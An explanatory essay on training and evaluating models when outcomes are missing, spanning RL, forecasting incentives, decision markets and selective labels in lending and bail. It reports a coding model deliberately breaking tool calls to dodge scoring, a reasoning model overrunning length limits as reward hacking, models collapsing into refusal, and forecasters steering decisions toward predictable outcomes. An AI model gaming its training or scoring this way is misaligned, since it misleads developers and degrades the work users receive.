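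The clearest incident comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls*, which must follow a set format. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) reports that the training program originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If discarding an example amounts to skipping the update, the calculation predicts this behavior, because a broken call is worth b, which is more than the expected reward on a hard task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

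Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often Composer broke its tool calls, and they describe no controlled comparison.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran such an experiment on a language model that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Attempts that reached the length limit had no final answer to grade. In one run, about 40 percent of attempts reached the limit at the start. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, and the baseline for each problem was the average over 16 attempts. They tried three ways of handling the unfinished attempts, and the table shows what each implies for a problem where 60 percent of attempts finish and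 half of those are correct.

| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Implied no-score payoff | What happened to the unfinished share |
|---|---|---|
| Record zero | 0 | Fell |
| Skip the update, but count them as zero in the baseline | 0.3 | Between the other two |
| Skip the update and leave them out of the baseline | 0.5 | Rose steadily |

A finished attempt in this example gets an average reward of 0.5, so finishing is better when an unscored attempt gets 0 or 0.3. When an unscored attempt gets 0.5, an average attempt does equally well either way, but one heading for a wrong answer does better by running over the limit. Training with the 0.5 reward raised accuracy on finished attempts but lowered overall accuracy. He and colleagues write that this looks like "a form of reward hacking", meaning that training raised the measured reward without improving the work. When they later allowed four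 times the length, all three models were equally accurate. The researchers decided to record unfinished attempts as zero.

A rise in length alone doesn't prove avoidance, because longer reasoning can also be better reasoning. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) skip some overlong answers to encourage longer solutions to coding problems. The more they skipped, the faster the outputs grew towards the length limit. They got better final results by skipping only a proportion of these answers, and never those that were graded incorrect or had become repetitive.

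Skipping answers can also harm training without teaching the model to avoid being scored. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were long enough to hit the length limit. Discarding them left too few attempts at each problem to compare, and learning stalled until the limit was raised.

In all these cases, the model's output was broken, unfinished or absent. No published experiment or incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a trained model avoiding being scored by giving a forecast that leads a person to cancel the test.

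### When a model may decline to answer

Some developers deliberately set the reward a model gets for avoiding a score. To discourage false statements, they give a language model 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The training program has the correct answer to every question, so no outcome is missing, but the model can still avoid a score by declining. With λ at 4.5, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for declining gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

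However, training can overshoot the intended threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that within ten updates a language model stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. Their analysis applies when answering everything would lose points on average and all questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer. Losses on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. As it answers less often, it receives fewer scores that could correct it. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, but its corrective effect weakens by the same factor. Recovery is possible in principle but very slow.

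Comparing attempts within a group adds to the problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, gets six wrong at −1 each and declines twice at 0. The average is −0.75. Declining scores 0.75 above that, so training makes it more likely, even if the model could have answered correctly. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups like this dominate what models learn about declining, and can cause models to collapse into refusal early in training.

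Che and colleagues fix this by making the model answer every training question and state its confidence, then scoring both. They use a confidence threshold to decide which answers to withhold, but only after training. The model therefore can't avoid being scored during training, and in their experiments it answered more questions, more accurately and with better-calibrated confidence. A bank can't copy this directly because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

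### Learning from records of past decisions

A related problem arises when a company trains a new system on an old one's records. An advertising log shows which ad the old system chose for each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, but not whether the visitor would have clicked a different ad. A standard method multiplies each recorded loss by h/p and averages the results, where h is the new system's probability of making the recorded choice and p is the old system's. A record gets a weight of zero if the new system would never make that choice.

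*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gives an example in which a learner exploits those weights. There are ten options, one of them right for each type of visitor, with a loss of −2 for the right option and −1 for the others. The old system chose at random, and each type of visitor appears once in the log. A new system that repeats the logged choices gets a weight of 10 on every record, for an estimated loss of −10 or lower, although no system's true loss can be below −2. Adding 2 to every loss rewards avoiding the logged choices instead. A system that never repeats a logged choice then has an estimated loss of zero, the same as the best possible system, even if most of its choices are wrong.

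Their *self-normalised* estimator divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights, so adding a constant to every loss shifts every system's estimate by the same amount. In effect, the estimator gives unmatched records the average loss of the matched ones, much as skipping an update gives an untested output the value b. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) cites earlier proofs that, for learning, this division is equivalent to subtracting a baseline.

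The fix works only if the old system's choices had full support, meaning that every action had some chance of being chosen. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting where the new system can choose actions outside the range the old one tried. Doing so shrinks the sum of the weights and raises the estimated reward, so the learner again gains by choosing actions the data doesn't cover.

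Unlike the bank's model, this learner cannot create a gap in the log, because the log was finished before training began. It only gets an overly favorable estimate, and its choices will be tested once the company uses it.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. This selection can favour versions that avoid being scored, even if every version learned from supervised updates that never reward avoidance.

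Suppose two versions each handle 1,000 applicants, and the bank lends to those whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.6. Half the applicants have a 0.95 chance of repaying and half have a 0.7 chance. Version A predicts both correctly, so the bank lends to everyone and A's average penalty is about 0.129. Version B, by an accident of training, predicts 0.5 for the weaker half. The bank therefore lends only to the stronger half, and B's average penalty on those loans is about 0.048. The bank keeps version B because its average is lower, although B's average would have been about 0.149, worse than A's, if everyone had received a loan.

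*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated a similar effect with models that could make their own future data easier to predict. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Models trained by ordinary updates almost never exploited this. Under *population-based training*, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later. Moving the models between separate copies of the environment meant that another model got the benefit. This largely prevented the behavior in simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

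In the comments on a post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter named Ofer imagined an extreme version of such selection, in which a program leaves a model unchanged whenever it succeeds and scrambles its parameters whenever it fails. If the program ran for long enough, it would end up with a model whose behaviour secures its future successes. If an untested case doesn't count as a failure, a model that gets everyone refused is never scrambled, whereas one that lends to ten applicants, with a 0.95 chance of success on each, has about a 60 percent chance of staying unchanged.

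Dai replied that gradient updates on a single episode should steer a model away from such behaviour when it makes the current episode worse. Another commenter, evhub, thought that training might still produce models that pursue results beyond the current episode, if those models are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this for the supervised case, and the two did not settle the question.

The bank can remove version B's advantage by scoring both versions on the same 1,000 loans, where A wins with a score of 0.129 to B's 0.149. But to do that, it needs loans to the weaker half. If it has used only version B, its records contain only applicants from the stronger half, for whom both versions predict 0.95, so the two versions tie.

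## Forecasts that lead to projects being abandoned

The marketing researchers Chaim Ehrman and Steven Shugan, who wrote *The Forecaster's Dilemma*, had forecast the sales of new products for clients. Clients asked for unbiased forecasts, but there was sometimes pressure to give biased ones. Using theory and data, Ehrman and Shugan found that one effect makes an unbiased forecaster's record look worse than it should, and a separate effect gives her a reason to bias her forecasts.

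### Why an unbiased forecaster can look too optimistic

Suppose a company considers 300 products, each of which would sell 100,000 units and needs to sell 90,000 to break even. A forecaster who doesn't know this predicts sales of 80,000 for a third of the products, 100,000 for another third and 120,000 for the rest, so her forecasts are right on average. The company launches the 200 products with forecasts above 90,000. Those forecasts average 110,000, but the products sell 100,000 each, so she appears to overestimate sales by 10,000 units on average. Her low forecasts would have balanced this, but the company never launched those products. Ehrman and Shugan call this the Survivor's Curse.

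A second forecaster takes 20,000 off every figure and forecasts 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000. The company launches only the last hundred products, and each sells exactly what she forecast. Her record looks perfect, but the company has dropped 200 profitable products instead of 100. Ehrman and Shugan warn that tested forecasts can look completely unbiased even when the forecaster was pessimistic before the launch. A client might therefore worry about a record that shows no optimism, since some failed launches may be justified.

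The first forecaster is unbiased in the sense that her errors average out to zero, but the products she expects to sell 120,000 sell only 100,000. If she had checked her past forecasts for this pattern, she would have lowered her high forecasts and raised her low ones. A forecaster who makes that correction is *calibrated*, which for probabilities means that 70 percent of the cases she rates at 0.7 come true. This holds even if the company tests only her higher forecasts, so she doesn't suffer from the curse.

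People seem to find it hard to correct their forecasts for noise. *From Noise to Bias* (2022), which reports five experiments on new-product decisions, proposes that people use a noisy impression as their forecast without allowing for the noise. Their errors average out across products judged one at a time, but the product they choose tends to be one they have overestimated. More complicated information made the overestimate larger, even when it implied the same forecast. A second, independent forecast for the chosen product made the overestimate smaller.

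### Pressure to be pessimistic

The second effect is an incentive to forecast low, because the profit lost to a pessimistic forecast stays hidden. Ehrman and Shugan call this pressure Prophet's Fear. They found that it grows with the forecast's influence on the launch and is generally absent when the forecast has no influence.

The squared-error penalty shows why influence matters. A forecaster believes that a product has a chance q of success, and a cancelled product costs her nothing. If she reports q, the company launches with probability L. If she reports q − d instead, the probability of a launch falls by md, where m measures her influence. Her expected penalty is

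(L − md)[q(1 − q) + d²].

For small d, lowering the report by d reduces her expected penalty by about mdq(1 − q), because the company is less likely to run the test, and increases it by about Ld², because the forecast is less accurate. The first effect is proportional to d and the second to d², so if she has any influence on the decision, she gains by lowering her forecast at least slightly. The best amount is roughly mq(1 − q)/(2L). If q and L are both 0.5, she lowers her forecast by about 0.05 when m is 0.2 and by a little over 0.1 when m is 0.4.

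Economists have modelled a manager who privately learns how good a project is and needs approval to start it. If his pay follows the market's estimate of his ability, he rejects too many projects, because he dislikes risk and a failure might reveal that he isn't very able. If his wage can rise but never fall, he proposes too many, and the company has to ration its capital.

Ehrman and Shugan think no remedy is perfect, but they advise clients to experiment and to seek more accurate forecasts. Accuracy helps with both effects. If the first forecaster's errors had been 5,000 units instead of 20,000, the company would have launched all 300 products and found her right on average. A forecaster who is nearly certain of an outcome also expects only a small penalty, so she has little to gain by avoiding the test. Ehrman and Shugan also suggest that forecasters state what sales would be if the company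 launched the product. This makes clear what the forecast is about, but the company can check it only by launching the product.

### Choosing one project out of several

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker, such as a company choosing between projects, who gets an expert's forecast of each option's chance of success and then takes the option with the highest forecast. No payment rule can strictly reward the expert for honesty about the options left untried.

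Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), give a short proof for markets that also works for a single expert. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects, and two experts both think project A has a 0.6 chance of success. One thinks project B has a 0.1 chance and the other thinks 0.2. To strictly reward honesty, the payment rule would have to make the first expert expect more from reporting 0.1 for B, and the second expect more from reporting 0.2. But the company picks A after either report, so B's outcome never affects the payment. Because the experts agree about A, each report has the same expected payment for both of them, so no payment rule can strictly reward both for honesty.

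The company can still make the right choice if a weaker condition holds: the expert does best by being honest about the project the company picks, and gains nothing by lying about the others. Othman and Sandholm showed that no *symmetric* scoring rule meets this condition when the company picks the project with the highest forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so correctly predicting a failure with 0.9 confidence earns the same score as correctly predicting a success with 0.9 confidence.

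In their example, one project has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. The expert's score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

| Report for first project | Report for second project | Company picks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | First | 1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Second | 1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756 |

The expert gains by talking the company out of the project that is twice as likely to succeed, because the other project will probably fail and its outcome is therefore easier to predict. Any symmetric proper scoring rule, including squared error, has this fault because it gives an honest expert her lowest expected score when the probability of success is 0.5.

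The rule 2ry − r² from the earlier loan example avoids the problem by treating success as better than failure. That is easy when a project can only succeed or fail, but if it can end in many ways, the company has to put a value on each outcome.

### Talking down the better developer

In a decision market, each trader's payment depends on how much she improved the forecast that the company ends up testing. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing the project on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert then joins the market who believes A's chance is 70 percent and B's is 80 percent.

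If the expert is honest, she raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve B's forecast. If she also lowers B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A. With squared-error scoring, she then expects to earn (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The manager ends up with a developer who is less likely to finish on time, and nobody tests her forecast for B.

Using the score 2ry − r² doesn't help, because the market subtracts the previous forecast's score from each forecaster's own. This cancels the bonus for success, so a forecaster's reward depends only on the size of her correction. She therefore wants the manager to choose the option the market was most wrong about, whether or not it is good.

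The lie is risky if other people can still trade. Suppose she pushes B down to 65 percent, a later trader moves it back to 80, and the manager hires B. The company then scores her on a change that made B's forecast worse, and she expects to lose (0.8 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.02. The incentive to lie is therefore strongest for the last trader. Chen and colleagues remove this incentive by making the manager choose partly at random, giving every candidate some chance of being hired, but many managers would refuse to hire the worse developer because of a random draw. Two other proposals let the decision-maker always pick the best option.

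### Paying the expert with a share of the project

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, starts with a company that asks an expert which project to choose, follows her advice, and gives her a share of the result. She then wants the company to choose the project with the highest expected utility, where *utility* measures how good an outcome is for the company. She earns nothing from a cancelled project, so she has no reason to understate the value of a good one.

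The company can also find out how good she thinks the project is by selling shares to her at a rising price. Suppose each share pays out the project's utility, between 0 and 1, and she can buy fractions of a share. The price starts at zero and always equals half the number of shares she holds. If she expects a utility of 0.6, she stops at 1.2 shares, because beyond that the price exceeds 0.6. She pays 0.36 in total and expects 0.72 back. The rule 2ry − r² is equivalent, since reporting r amounts to buying 2r shares for r².

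This arrangement lets the company learn little else. If the expert is to recommend the best project, the company can strictly reward her for revealing its expected utility, but not for revealing the chance of any particular outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two projects, one that is best for the company but equally likely to end in any of several ways, and another that is certain to end badly. If the expert's pay depends on how accurately she predicts the outcome of the project she recommends, she recommends the one that is certain to end badly. With ten possible outcomes, their version of the Brier score gives her 1 for that project and an average of 0.1 for the best one.

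A milder reward for accuracy also fails. Two projects can have the same expected utility but different chances of each outcome, and a third can be equally likely to turn out like either. The expert must expect the same pay from all three, or she would recommend the one that pays her more even when another is slightly better for the company. But under any rule that strictly rewards accurate probabilities, her expected pay for the third project is lower than the average for the first two, because the third is harder to predict.

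An expert whom a drug company pays in shares would have good reason to name the best drug and its overall value, but no particular reason to be accurate about the chance of a rare side effect. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, since anyone who profits from a bad result will want the company to choose badly.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

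*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses at least two forecasters to obtain a full forecast for the chosen option. Each forecaster receives her own score for that option minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. The company judges each option only by its most favourable forecast and picks the option with the highest one.

Scoring each forecaster relative to the other changes Othman and Sandholm's example. Suppose two forecasters both know that the projects have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. If both are honest, each expects a relative score of zero whichever project the company picks. An easily predicted project would raise both forecasters' raw scores equally, so neither gains by steering the company towards it.

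If one forecaster reports 0.2 for the first project, the company still picks it because the other reported 0.5. She then expects to lose about 0.10 to her rival. If both report 0.2, the company picks the second project and both expect zero, but either could gain 0.10 by going back to 0.5. Overstating the forecast for the second project also fails. If both report 0.7, either can expect to gain about 0.19 by switching to the true 0.25, which doesn't change the company's choice.

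Hudson proves that this works in general. An *equilibrium* is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster could do better by changing only her own forecast. In every equilibrium, the company picks the option it would have picked if it had known the true probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that option. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, and therefore thinks such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

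The scheme doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the options the company rejects, but it limits how wrong they can be. If one forecaster puts the second project at 0.01, her rival can report just over 0.5 for it, get it chosen, and expect to win about 0.20. In this example, the rival can expect to gain this way if her report is below about 0.08, but not if it is between there and 0.5. Hudson also describes a decision rule under which the company chooses an option the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This strictly rewards honesty about every option, but if the forecasters make even small errors, the company ends up choosing at random.

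Zero is also a natural payoff for this scheme when there is nothing to score. If the company cancels everything, it has no forecasts to compare and pays nothing. Two equally good forecasters would also expect to earn zero on average from a test, so they have no reason to prefer a cancellation.

### When one forecaster knows more

All of this assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one of them doesn't, another can gain by misreporting, as the hiring example shows. Suppose the expert knows that developer A has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, while her rival thinks it is 50 percent. Both know that B has an 80 percent chance. Giving B a lower forecast wouldn't help her, because the manager would use the rival's more favourable one. But she can report just over 80 percent for A, so that the manager hires A. Her forecast is then wrong by 0.1 and her rival's by 0.2,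 so she expects to win 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. If she reported honestly, the manager would hire B and her expected winnings would be zero.

An AI developer might get around this by using two copies of one model, which know the same things. Each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy reasoned that the other would always match its forecast, it would expect a score of zero whatever it reported and have no reason to prefer the true forecast. In the online discussion of an early version, a commenter suggested giving the copies slightly different inputs, so that neither had a predictable advantage. The reply was that small differences might have large and sudden effects on the forecasts. In a later summary of the project, Hudson wrote that a version for forecasters with private information was the one notable result the project had not achieved, and doubted that it was possible.

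Hudson tested the scoring method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson designed the training to account for each forecast's effect on the decision, which ordinary supervised training does not do, so a network could learn to steer the decision towards predictable outcomes. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the simulated decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising.

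In another experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer the decision and tried to train them to stop. Making two slightly different forecasts from the same network compete worked faster and more thoroughly than removing the decision's effect from training. But the decision-maker in these experiments chose partly at random, favouring actions with better forecasts, so the experiments test the scoring method better than they test the claim that a company can always take the best option. Results were similar when the decision-maker never took actions with below-median forecasts.

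### Is the competition necessary?

One of the two people who devised the share scheme asked in the same discussion what the competition added, since a company with two well-informed forecasters could give them separate jobs. The first would recommend a project and receive a share of the result. The second would forecast how that project will turn out and receive an ordinary proper score. Neither would gain by lying, even if they had different information.

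Hudson's side answered that the share scheme requires the company to express what it wants as a number. If it could do that reliably, it could train an AI system to pursue the number directly and wouldn't need forecasts. The critic replied that the company doesn't have to write down its values in advance, because it only has to judge the one outcome that happens. Under the competitive scheme, it has to compare sets of possible outcomes, which is much harder. Forecasters might then look for projects whose forecasts appeal to a human reader, whether or not the projects are good.

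Hudson's side also thought it safer for a person to see the likely consequences before choosing. The critic pointed out that the share scheme allows this too, since the company can ask for a full forecast of each option, choose one, and pay according to the result. The critic conceded that the competition has one clear advantage. Paying by results works only for a company that wants the highest expected utility, while the competition also works for other consistent preferences, such as refusing any project with more than a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy.

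Separate jobs seem better for a company that can measure results in money, since they don't depend on the forecasters knowing the same things. The competition is more useful if nobody can be trusted to judge the result afterwards. Hudson's paper describes this problem as a weakness of basing rewards on results, because an outcome may change what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it. For example, an AI system rewarded for results might recommend a project that lets it influence the people who grade it.

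Neither scheme gives a forecaster much reason to study options she expects the company to reject. In the critic's example, the options are chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A forecaster who is sure nobody will choose the mud has little reason to work out what eating it would be like.

### What happened to abandoned projects

It is hard to establish how often companies drop good projects, because nobody can compile a failure rate for products that were never launched. Failures among launched products are easier to count. Choffray and Lilien found failure rates of 35 to 41 percent in a 1986 study, and the trade magazine Frozen Food Digest put the rate in US grocery retailing at 70 to 80 percent in 1997.

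Occasionally another company picks up an abandoned project. Eli Lilly stopped developing the antibiotic daptomycin after early trials at high doses showed harmful effects on muscle. Cubist licensed it in 1997 and gave it once a day instead of twice, which reduced the problem, and US regulators approved it in 2003. The drug had more potential than its abandonment suggested, but Lilly's forecast may still have been right for the dosing plan it had tested.

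Other revived drugs fail. GlaxoSmithKline abandoned the Alzheimer's drug intepirdine, and Axovant bought it in 2014 for an initial $5 million. It failed in a large trial in 2017. Companies that buy abandoned drugs choose the ones they think most promising, so even a complete list of revivals wouldn't show the success rate for all abandoned drugs. A list of well-known revivals would be worse, since a drug that reaches patients gets more attention than one that fails again.

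A forecast that a project would probably fail may have been accurate even if the project succeeds without any changes, just as some refused loan applicants would have repaid. The success is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, and even weaker evidence that the forecaster was trying to avoid a test. Showing that she was would take something like a private estimate of the project's chances that was higher than the one she gave the company.

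A fairer check follows up every forecast in a group, whether or not the project went ahead. Researchers came close to this with 559 new product ideas that experts at an inventors' assistance programme had rated. The programme only advised inventors, so they could go ahead despite a poor forecast. The experts ranked the ideas well by their chance of reaching the market, but neglected how often new ideas reach the market in general.

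This follow-up recorded whether each idea reached the market, so an inventor who gave up because of an unfavorable forecast would have made that forecast look correct. In those cases, the outcome was recorded, but the forecast had changed it. Some of the experts' apparent skill at ranking ideas may therefore come from inventors taking their advice.

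## Learning and evaluating when only accepted cases have outcomes

Inventors could go ahead despite a poor rating, but a defendant whom a judge jails cannot show that he would have come back to court.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider a court that wants to know whether an algorithm would make better release decisions than its judges. For each past defendant, the court has a file x, with details such as age, charge and criminal record, and the judge's decision t. It has the outcome y, whether the defendant came back to court, only if the judge released him. The judges' decisions therefore determine which cases the court can use to test the algorithm. A lender comparing a new model with its loan officers is in the same position, with repayment as the outcome.

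### Why accuracy on accepted cases does not carry over

Judges try to release the safer defendants, so the released defendants don't represent everyone. The missing outcomes would do little harm if judges released people at random.

Some of the resulting differences appear in the file, and an analyst can try to correct for them. If judges release one in four defendants with a long criminal record, she can count each of those released four times, which gives the group its proper weight. This works only if judges release some defendants of every kind, a condition called full support. If they jail everyone with a particular kind of record, she has no outcomes from that group to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the file contains everything the judge knew.

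Judges often see things that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty come to the bail hearing with a relative who promises to bring them back for trial, and 5 of these would miss it if released. The other 50 come alone, and 25 of them would miss trial if released. The judge notices the relatives, releases the first 50 and jails the rest. The clerk doesn't record who brought a relative.

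A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with this file miss trial 10 percent of the time, and that figure is exactly right for other released defendants. But if the court then releases everyone with this file, 30 percent miss trial. Reweighting can't fix the estimate, because the released and jailed defendants look the same on paper. Statisticians call a factor like the relative an *unobservable*, or an unmeasured confounder, because it affects both the decision and the outcome and is missing from the data.

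The model has correctly learned how often defendants with this file miss trial when a judge has chosen to release them, but the court wants to know how often they would miss it if the model chose. The two rates can be the same. If something irrelevant, such as how close it was to lunchtime, had swayed the judge instead, the jailed defendants would have been no riskier than the released ones, and the 10 percent would have applied to them too. The court can't tell from its records which kind of reason swayed the judge.

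### Retraining on accepted cases

A model can keep such errors indefinitely, even with no incentive to hide them. In a simple example from Valdrighi and colleagues, a bank ends up lending only to the smaller of two groups.

Each applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for nine applicants in ten and 1 for the rest. Everyone would repay. The model has one parameter θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to a maximum B, and it predicts a repayment chance of

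σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)).

The bank lends when θx is at least 0, that is, when the predicted chance is at least 0.5. Training uses the logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

If the bank could see everyone's outcome, the average penalty would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 over the whole range, the penalty rises with θ, and the best choice is θ = 0. The model then predicts 0.5 for everybody, and the bank lends to everybody.

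Now suppose the bank starts with any θ above 0. It refuses everyone with x = −1, so the only outcomes it sees are repayments from people with x = 1. The average penalty on those repayments is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B. The next loans go to the same small group, so retraining gives B again.

If B is 5, the model's average penalty on the bank's own loans is about 0.007, which looks very good. Its average penalty over all applicants is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the model with θ = 0.

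Valdrighi and colleagues chose the example to prove that the two answers can be as far apart as the range of θ allows. The example is contrived, since θ can't be negative and the model can't represent the case where everyone repays. But the applicants never change their behaviour in response to the model, so the whole gap between the two answers comes from the missing outcomes.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

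Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. In the simplest version, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict how the rejected ones would have behaved, adds those predictions to the data as if they were outcomes, and fits the model again.

With an ordinary logistic regression, this doesn't change the fitted model. Suppose the lender records a predicted default chance of 0.3 as three-tenths of a default. Refitting adjusts the model to reduce the gap between predictions and outcomes, and for the rejected applicants that gap is already zero. In the two-group example with B at 5, the bank would fill in a repayment chance of 0.007 for the larger group, and retraining would leave θ at 5. But because the dataset is now bigger, the usual formulas make the lender more confident in the same answer.

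Rounding the guesses is worse. If 300 rejected applicants each have a predicted default chance of 0.3, the lender expects 90 defaults among them, but if it rounds each prediction to the more likely outcome, it records all 300 as repayments.

Many lenders suspect that rejected applicants are riskier than their files suggest, because a loan officer may have noticed something the files leave out. Lenders can allow for this by multiplying the default rate they predict for rejected applicants. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 700 and sees 70 defaults. If it assumes that rejected applicants would default at twice the rate of accepted ones, the overall default rate is 13 percent. If it assumes three times the rate, the overall rate is 16 percent. The lender's records fit both assumptions equally well, so it cannot use them to choose the multiplier.

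Repayment records from other lenders add some evidence, but only about applicants whom someone else accepted, perhaps on different terms.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes only where experts agree. Suppose every judge in a city jails defendants who have threatened a witness. The outcomes of releasing such defendants are never observed, so a model trained on released defendants has to extrapolate, and it may rate a young man with no convictions as low-risk despite the threat. The method adds cases like this to the training data, labeled with the outcome that the judges' shared decision implies, so that the model can learn "what humans already seem to know".

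This works only if the agreement comes from expertise. Loan officers who trained at the same bank may all refuse applicants from one district out of habit or prejudice. Filling in defaults for those applicants would build the officers' bias into the model's training data. It would also corrupt the evaluation, because a model that reproduced this bias would score better on the filled-in data than one that didn't.

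When nobody knows whether the experts are right, the paper suggests using the same data for evaluation instead. For example, a lender could train one model with the filled-in cases and one without, then look for applicants on whom the models differ. Ordinary training would overturn the experts' consistent decisions about these applicants, so their cases are worth investigating before anyone relies on either model.

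### How much the missing outcomes could matter

A lender that doesn't want to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid can calculate the range of default rates consistent with its records. Suppose it accepts 70 percent of applicants and 10 percent of those default. Accepted applicants who default then make up 7 percent of all applicants. The rejected 30 percent might all have repaid or all have defaulted. If everyone had received a loan, the default rate would therefore have been between 7 and 37 percent.

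The width of this range equals the share of applicants the lender rejects. Ten times as many applications would make the estimates of 7 and 37 percent more precise but leave them 30 points apart. Only an assumption or a new kind of evidence can narrow the range. For instance, if the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones, the lower end rises to 10 percent.

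A more flexible assumption limits how different the two groups can be. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) states this limit in terms of *odds*, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A number Γ (gamma) limits the ratio between the odds for rejected and accepted applicants with the same file. When Γ is 1, the odds are the same for both groups. When Γ is 2, the odds for rejected applicants are between half and twice those for accepted ones. If all the files in the example are alike, a Γ of 2 means that between 5.3 and 18.2 percent of the rejected applicants would default, and the overall rate is between 8.6 and 12.5 percent. That range is much more useful than 7 to 37 percent, but the lender can't tell from its records whether 2 is the right value for Γ.

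### Finding a better rule without knowing the missing outcomes

Some comparisons between rules have the same result whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender is reviewing a rule that would accept all 100 applicants of a certain type. Loan officers accepted 80 of them, of whom 55 defaulted and 25 repaid. An alternative rule would reject all 100 and treat everyone else as the first rule does. Accepting someone who would default and rejecting someone who would repay both count as mistakes.

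| | Mistakes if the other 20 would all repay | Mistakes if the other 20 would all default |
|---|---|---|
| **Current rule: accept all 100** | 55 | 75 |
| **Alternative: reject all 100** | 45 | 25 |

The alternative makes at least 10 fewer mistakes in every case. The lender needed only the first column to establish this, because it shows the case least favorable to the alternative, in which the current rule is right about every applicant with a missing outcome.

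Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this into a general test for a rule that affects two groups of people. A rule is on their *frontier* if no other rule can improve accuracy in either group, or narrow the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, without doing worse on another of these three measures. When a rule fails the test, they show how to construct one replacement that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, and doesn't widen the gap. The method requires no assumption about why the outcomes are missing, and the replacement has the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy of any that doesn't widen the gap.

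Passing the test shows only that a rule would be on the frontier under some set of missing outcomes, so the rule may still be a bad one. The test is also of little use for people whom nobody accepts. If a bank has never lent to a certain type of applicant, the assumption most favourable to its rule is that all of them would have defaulted, in which case no alternative can improve on rejecting them. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant. A bank with a fixed threshold doesn't meet that condition, and its wrong rejections are the errors it most needs to find.

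Their method can locate the frontier itself if accepted and rejected people with the same file would behave alike. That assumption can fail, as it does for the defendants with relatives in court. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

### The largest errors

A lender or hospital may care more about a model's worst errors than about its average error. Mansouri's paper concerns *tail risk*, the average penalty over the worst 5 percent of cases, or another chosen share. These errors can go entirely undetected when outcomes are missing.

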